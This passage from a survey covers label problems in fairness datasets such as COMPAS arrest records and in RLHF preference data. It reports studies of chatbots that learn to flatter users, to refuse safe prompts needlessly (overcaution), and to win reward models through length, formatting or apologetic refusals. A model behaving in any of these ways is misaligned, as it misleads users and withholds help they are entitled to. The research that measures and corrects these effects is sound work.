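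No income cut-off is correct, because income is continuous and the task doesn't correspond to a real decision. *FETA* (2022) uses $30,000 because unfairness appeared to be most severe there. This makes the test demanding, but its results may not hold at other cut-offs. Ding and colleagues also published larger datasets from a newer survey, including one of 1.66 million people for predicting income. They kept $50,000 as its standard cut-off so that it could replace Adult, and offered other cut-offs as well. In the new data, disparities varied greatly between states, and more data did not necessarily reduce them.

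### Arrests in the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it for racial bias in 2016, and ProPublica's data on Florida defendants became another standard test for fairness methods. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that the data records whether police arrested a person again, not whether the person committed another crime. Police miss many crimes and patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, so errors in the label correlate with race.

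The inputs have the same problem. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who read the same arrest record differently depending on the person's race. She inferred little from a Black man's three past arrests, because police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, but she thought three arrests suggested serious trouble for a White man. A model that receives only the number of arrests cannot make this distinction.

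Restricting the label to violent crime may reduce the error but does not remove it, because the chance of arrest for a violent offence also varies with the offender's race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a choice between plentiful data on all arrests and scarcer but more meaningful data on arrests for violent crimes.

Other pretrial tools use missed court dates as the label for "flight risk". According to surveys, people often miss court because of work, transport or scheduling problems. A text-message reminder or free childcare might help them, but the label puts them in the same category as people who have fled.

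*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also mistakenly kept too many people who were rearrested, which inflated the rate of reoffending. Bao and colleagues describe the underlying problem as different follow-up periods for people who were and were not rearrested. Suppose the records cover two full years for 100 defendants, 40 of whom are rearrested, and a shorter period for another 100, 25 of whom are rearrested. If a researcher keeps those 25 but drops the other 75 for lack of follow-up, the rate becomes 65 out of 125, or 52%, instead of the 40% among defendants with two full years of records.

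Anyone who compares the dates can find and correct that mistake. Replacing arrests with offences is much harder. Obermeyer and colleagues could check costs against diagnoses and laboratory results because the hospital had all three, but no court has a full record of who committed crimes. Bao and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to use such data as a general test of fairness methods.

### Why a search for correlations misses a wrong label

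A search like G-AUDIT's has no information about what the recorded label leaves out. In the following invented example, police arrest 10% of one group and 5% of another, for two different reasons:

| Explanation | Group | Commit an offence | Offenders arrested | Arrested overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal policing | A | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| | B | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Unequal offending | A | 20% | 50% | 10% |
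| | B | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The dataset contains only the last column, which is the same under both explanations, so any statistic calculated from group and arrest, including mutual information, will also be the same. Collecting more arrest records or testing on new cases will not show which explanation is right. Extra labels from annotators who misread a dialect would likewise repeat their error.

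A wrong label can also correlate with group membership in a way that looks reassuring. In the hospital data, Black patients' care cost 12% more than White patients' on average, so an auditor looking only at costs would have no reason to suspect that a cost label would work against Black patients. The auditor would also need to know that Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions. AEquity could flag the cost label only because Gulamali and colleagues also supplied data on chronic conditions for comparison.

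Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same limit in choosing a model's inputs. They prove that, under certain conditions, a developer should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome. For example, suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. The person in that area is more likely to be arrested again. But if the area has little effect on behaviour, they probably committed fewer offences to reach the same number of arrests, and may be less likely to offend again.

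A developer can calculate the first relationship from the data but has to make an assumption about the second. The researchers tried a range of assumptions on 25,918 felony cases from a US county, using simulated offences as the true outcome. Leaving out the location improved predictions of offending under some assumptions and worsened them under others, and it was impossible to tell from the arrest records alone which assumption was right.

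People who know the field can often narrow the possibilities. A nurse may know which patients skip appointments because they cannot leave work, and a criminologist will know how arrests differ from offences. Their answers to a few questions can reveal problems that are invisible in the table of data:

| Question | Health costs | COMPAS data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must happen before an event enters the record? | The patient reaches a doctor and receives treatment | Police learn of an offence and make an arrest |
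| Is this equally likely for everyone? | No, equally ill Black patients received less care | No, it depends partly on where police patrol |
| Whose outcome is missing? | People whose illness goes untreated | People in detention, who had no chance to be rearrested |
| What else could measure the outcome? | Diagnoses, laboratory results | People's own reports of offending |

An auditor can test these answers but can't treat them as proof, since experts can share a blind spot, as the actuaries' use of cost suggests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome for a small group of people if measuring it for everyone would be too expensive. Even if the group is too small to train a model, an auditor can use it to check whether people with the same recorded label have the same need.

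## Preference data for chatbots: what the raters' choices reward

Chatbot developers also train on a proxy label. They want answers that are helpful, accurate and safe, but they record which of two answers a person chose. Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two answers and the choice. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

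The reward model gives each answer a score, and a standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If one answer's reward score is one point higher than another's, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing it, and a three-point lead raises that chance to 95%. Only the gap matters, so a reward model can learn which of two answers is better but not whether either is good. When the chatbot trains, the software subtracts a penalty from the score, which grows as the chatbot's answers drift from those of the original model. Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

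### What the Helpful and Harmless dataset contains

Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless dataset in 2022. About 73% of its 160,800 training pairs belong to the "helpful" part, for which crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful answer. For the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two, so the other became the preferred answer. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get more varied results.

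Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, carried out what they believe was the first outside audit of a preference dataset. Software sorted the attempts at provocation into ten topics, including theft, drugs, privacy and racist language. One group was mostly innocuous, with questions such as whether time flows only forward. The researchers then read 400 conversations to work out categories, and applied these to the preferred answers in a random tenth of the harmless part, about 4,200 conversations:

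| Preferred answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Acceptable: refuses, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, confusion, or a request for more details | 44.5% |
| Harmful: helps with the request or insults a group | 43.7% |

In one pair, a user posing as a detective asked about framing a homeless man for murder. The preferred answer asked whether the user had any homeless friends to choose from instead.

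The exact shares are uncertain. The researchers did the labelling themselves, and a second reading of 400 conversations gave a Cohen's kappa of only 0.50. The overall shares hardly changed between readings, although the published counts for one reading add up to 413 instead of 400. The categories also have no obvious place for a good answer to an innocuous question. But acceptable answers would still be in the minority even if the error were large.

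A harmful answer can be correctly labelled as preferred if the alternative is more harmful, and training a reward model requires only that comparison. It becomes a problem when developers treat the preferred answer as a good one. The common DPO recipe, which Chehbouni and colleagues followed in their experiments, begins by training the model to imitate all the preferred answers.

### Learning to be confused

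To see what models learn from the data, the researchers trained three older language models that had not had extensive safety training. Each learned from the helpful part alone, from the full dataset, and from a filtered version without the prompts that contained any of 50 identity words. The researchers then put 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts to each model, with 25 answers per prompt, and counted refusals:

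| Model | Safe prompts refused (helpful only / full / filtered) | Unsafe prompts refused (helpful only / full / filtered) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 33.7% / 23.2% | 0.1% / 61.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 16.0% / 17.2% | 1.4% / 44.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 26.0% / 21.4% | 1.0% / 62.5% / 59.3% |

The full dataset made the models refuse far more unsafe prompts, as Anthropic intended, but also many safe ones. Software counted the refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the count probably overstates the improvement in safety. When asked how to terminate a contract, for example, one model apologised and said it didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset and in 0.1% of those from GPT-2 trained on the helpful-only version. The models seem to have learned confusion as a way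 to be harmless, because so many of the preferred answers in the dataset were confused.

Refusals also varied by group. The researchers inserted each identity word in turn into the same 25 safe prompts about discrimination, so any difference in refusal rates was due to the word. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

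The likely source is an imbalance like the one in the Wikipedia comments. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part, where users were trying to provoke the model, while "young" and "old" were more common in the helpful part. Removing the pairs that contained identity words, only about 4% of the total, reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every word. However, the filtered models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, and the researchers did not try removing the same number of random pairs. The Wikipedia experiment had such a control, so its evidence about the cause is stronger.

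The audit also covered 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset's original paper. Fewer than half were about safety, and the auditors list only 16 as having used the data. About half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually as an unavoidable result of making models safer. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that poor data causes some of this trade-off. Their results support this for needless refusals, but the two goals would still conflict when a user asks for instructions to kill someone, however good the data.

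### Finding contradictory choices

The dataset is still in use, and Google researchers have since looked for pairs with the wrong label. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), they match each pair with 15 others that have similar prompts. They show a language model one of these neighbours as a worked example and measure how much this changes its confidence in the recorded choice. If the effect is unusually large in either direction, they use another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the pair with its most contradictory neighbour and decide whether either label is reversed.

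This found 2.2 times as many errors as checking random pairs. Correcting or deleting the flagged pairs before training raised accuracy by only 0.5–0.6% overall, and by 3.1–3.5% on test pairs whose labels the team had corrected. Scattered mistakes seem to do limited damage, perhaps because they partly cancel out. Consistent habits among raters could be more serious because they push the model in the same direction.

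The method also depends on a model's judgement. Song and colleagues report that trained models' predictions differed from the human label on 73–83% of the errors confirmed in the test set. This could mean that the labels are bad, or that the models share preferences that the raters do not.

### Longer answers

Length was one of the first such habits that researchers studied closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three preference datasets: answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions with votes from website users (Stack), and conversations with artificially generated preferences (RLCD). They trained a reward model and a chatbot on each. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

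| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the original model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the original model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

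WebGPT's raters slightly preferred longer answers, and this produced a reward model whose scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the model learned little from most pairs and was confident mainly about those in which raters had chosen the longer answer. The model used length as a shortcut, much as models trained on Waterbirds use the background.

The last two rows are surprising because a reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers. But they did not choose on length alone, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT. The penalty for drifting from the original model may have forced the chatbot to fill its longer answers with sensible detail.

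Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. On Stack, the resulting chatbot wrote shorter answers and beat the normally trained one 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found similar cues in 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 for PRISM, a dataset with raters from many countries. The study compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote them. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with ratings 5.6 points higher, and a similar increase in lists and headings with ratings 1.9 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.1 points lower.

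Tests of reward models can contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a standard test. Length and formatting predicted the labels in one group of questions, and markdown headers predicted them in another. Among the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label in essentially every case, so a reward model could do well on that part by recognising an apology.

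These are correlations, so a long answer may win because of its content rather than its length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for causes more directly by having a language model rewrite an answer to add or remove a single quality, such as jargon or vagueness. If the reward model scores the two versions differently, that quality is a more likely cause than the subject or the facts.

### Flattery

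Chatbots often agree with users who are wrong, and a common explanation is that raters reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three datasets: Helpful and Harmless; Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a website where visitors vote between answers from competing models; and Community Alignment, for which Meta recruited people in five countries. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items.

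The "gap" below is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful and Harmless | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters often rewarded agreement where it was appropriate, and Community Alignment had almost no overall gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple account that people teach chatbots to flatter. Putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, a larger effect than they found in the training data.

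Still, a weak preference in the data can become a strong one in the chatbot. Excluding ties, which were common, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, similar to the preference for longer answers on Stack. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that earlier research had not fully traced flattery from the comparisons through the reward model to the chatbot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises one account, in which the outcome depends on whether the original model's more agreeable answers tend to get higher rewards.

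A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that answers either agree with the user or do not, and are otherwise equally good. If raters choose the agreeable answer 59% of the time, the formula at the start of this section implies a score gap of about 0.36. If training then finds the best balance between the score and the penalty, the result is:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ weight of the penalty)

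With a penalty weight of 0.1, the value that Chehbouni and colleagues used for DPO, a chatbot that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 97% of the time. Real training stops well short of this point, and real answers differ in many ways besides agreement. But the arithmetic is similar to that of the classifier that guessed "woman" for every unclear picture of a cook, because training for the highest score can turn a modest majority in the data into nearly all of the output.

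### Finding preferences without a list

An auditor who tests for length and flattery will miss habits that nobody has thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for these with sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that other auditors used on descriptions of people in LAION-400M. Their method has three steps:

1. Software converts both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the difference from 32 features, using about four for each pair.
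2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop it if the results don't match the feature.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The first two steps do not use the raters' choices. They show which preferences a dataset can measure, since raters cannot express a preference between two answers that do not differ. In PRISM, for example, answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while answers in Community Alignment differed more in topics and values.

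The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Using only the features, they could predict choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model. Some of the features were:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful and Harmless | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
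| Helpful and Harmless | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7% |

Raters in different datasets often preferred opposite traits. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chances of being chosen on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered them in Helpful and Harmless. Developers commonly mix several datasets, so a chatbot may learn from contradictory choices. Choices can also conflict within one dataset. Uncertainty lowered an answer's chances in Helpful and Harmless as a whole, but Chehbouni and colleagues found that confused answers were often chosen in the harmless part. The larger helpful part probably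 dominates the average.

The sustainability result shows why somebody has to read the examples. Movva and colleagues found that the answers had brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant to the question. Without that context, the result looks like hostility to environmentalism, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Even if the raters objected only to irrelevant mentions, a reward model could learn to mark down the topic everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

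### What relabelling achieved

In the Chatbot Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, one answer typically correctly refused a toxic request while the other complied, and most voters chose the answer that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the label on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Its scores on other abilities did not change significantly.

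This is good evidence of propagation, because only the labels changed. But the improvement may be narrower than it looks. The safety questions are the ones where apologetic refusals predict the label almost perfectly, so the reward model may have learned to score refusals highly rather than to recognise danger. A fair check would include safe questions that sound dangerous, like those in Chehbouni and colleagues' tests. The researchers also did not train a chatbot with the reward model.

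Relabelling also affected the site's chatbot rankings. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Auditing instruction data

Developers usually train a chatbot to imitate example conversations, known as instruction data, before they use preferences. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an AI auditor for such data. GPT-5 reads 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 conversations and reports any pattern that could teach bad behaviour, such as fabrication, and how common it is. Researchers then use the report to predict how a model trained on the data will misbehave.

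The auditor's instructions warn that a rare pattern can still be serious. But if 10 of the 1,000 conversations contained such a pattern, a random sample of 150 would have about a 20% chance of including none of them.

### Can a preference be spurious?

Unlike a label for a tumour or a bird, a preference has no outside fact to match, so if people like long answers, it may seem odd to call their choice a mistake. Singhal and colleagues themselves say that length may be legitimate to reward, since longer answers can be more informative. Anthropic asked raters of helpfulness to consider comprehensiveness.

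Some of the preference for length is genuine. Chen and colleagues searched the raters' written comments and found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% had asked at least once for a shorter one. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. But the median answer in PRISM was 57 words, so raters who wanted longer answers did not necessarily want more than 500 words. A reward model that learns "longer is better" from short answers may keep applying the rule to long ones.

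Other choices depend on a guess about the facts. For example, a rater comparing two answers about the dose of a medicine might pick the more confident one, which is wrong. If the rater would switch after seeing the correct dose, the choice was a judgement about accuracy, and confidence was a spurious cue to it. A preference for a detailed recipe over a brief one is real if no new fact would change it.

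There is some evidence of such guessing. In PRISM, people tended to see longer answers as more factual, although the association was weak. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, Song and colleagues found invented citations and wrong dates in answers with the top rating for helpfulness. They suggest that raters favour fluent, well-formatted text. The raters presumably hadn't noticed that the citations were invented.

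Chatbot Arena visitors who asked for something toxic and voted for the answer that supplied it over a refusal probably meant what they chose. Reversing their votes puts the developer's judgement, and the interests of people whom the answer might harm, ahead of what the voters wanted. That can be the right decision, but developers should describe it as a policy and not as data cleaning.

The choice of raters therefore matters as much as their accuracy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of people, sometimes within the company that builds the model. A wider pool would represent more tastes, but it wouldn't help with facts that few raters can check. For those facts, developers could give some raters a verified answer before they choose and see which preferences stay the same.
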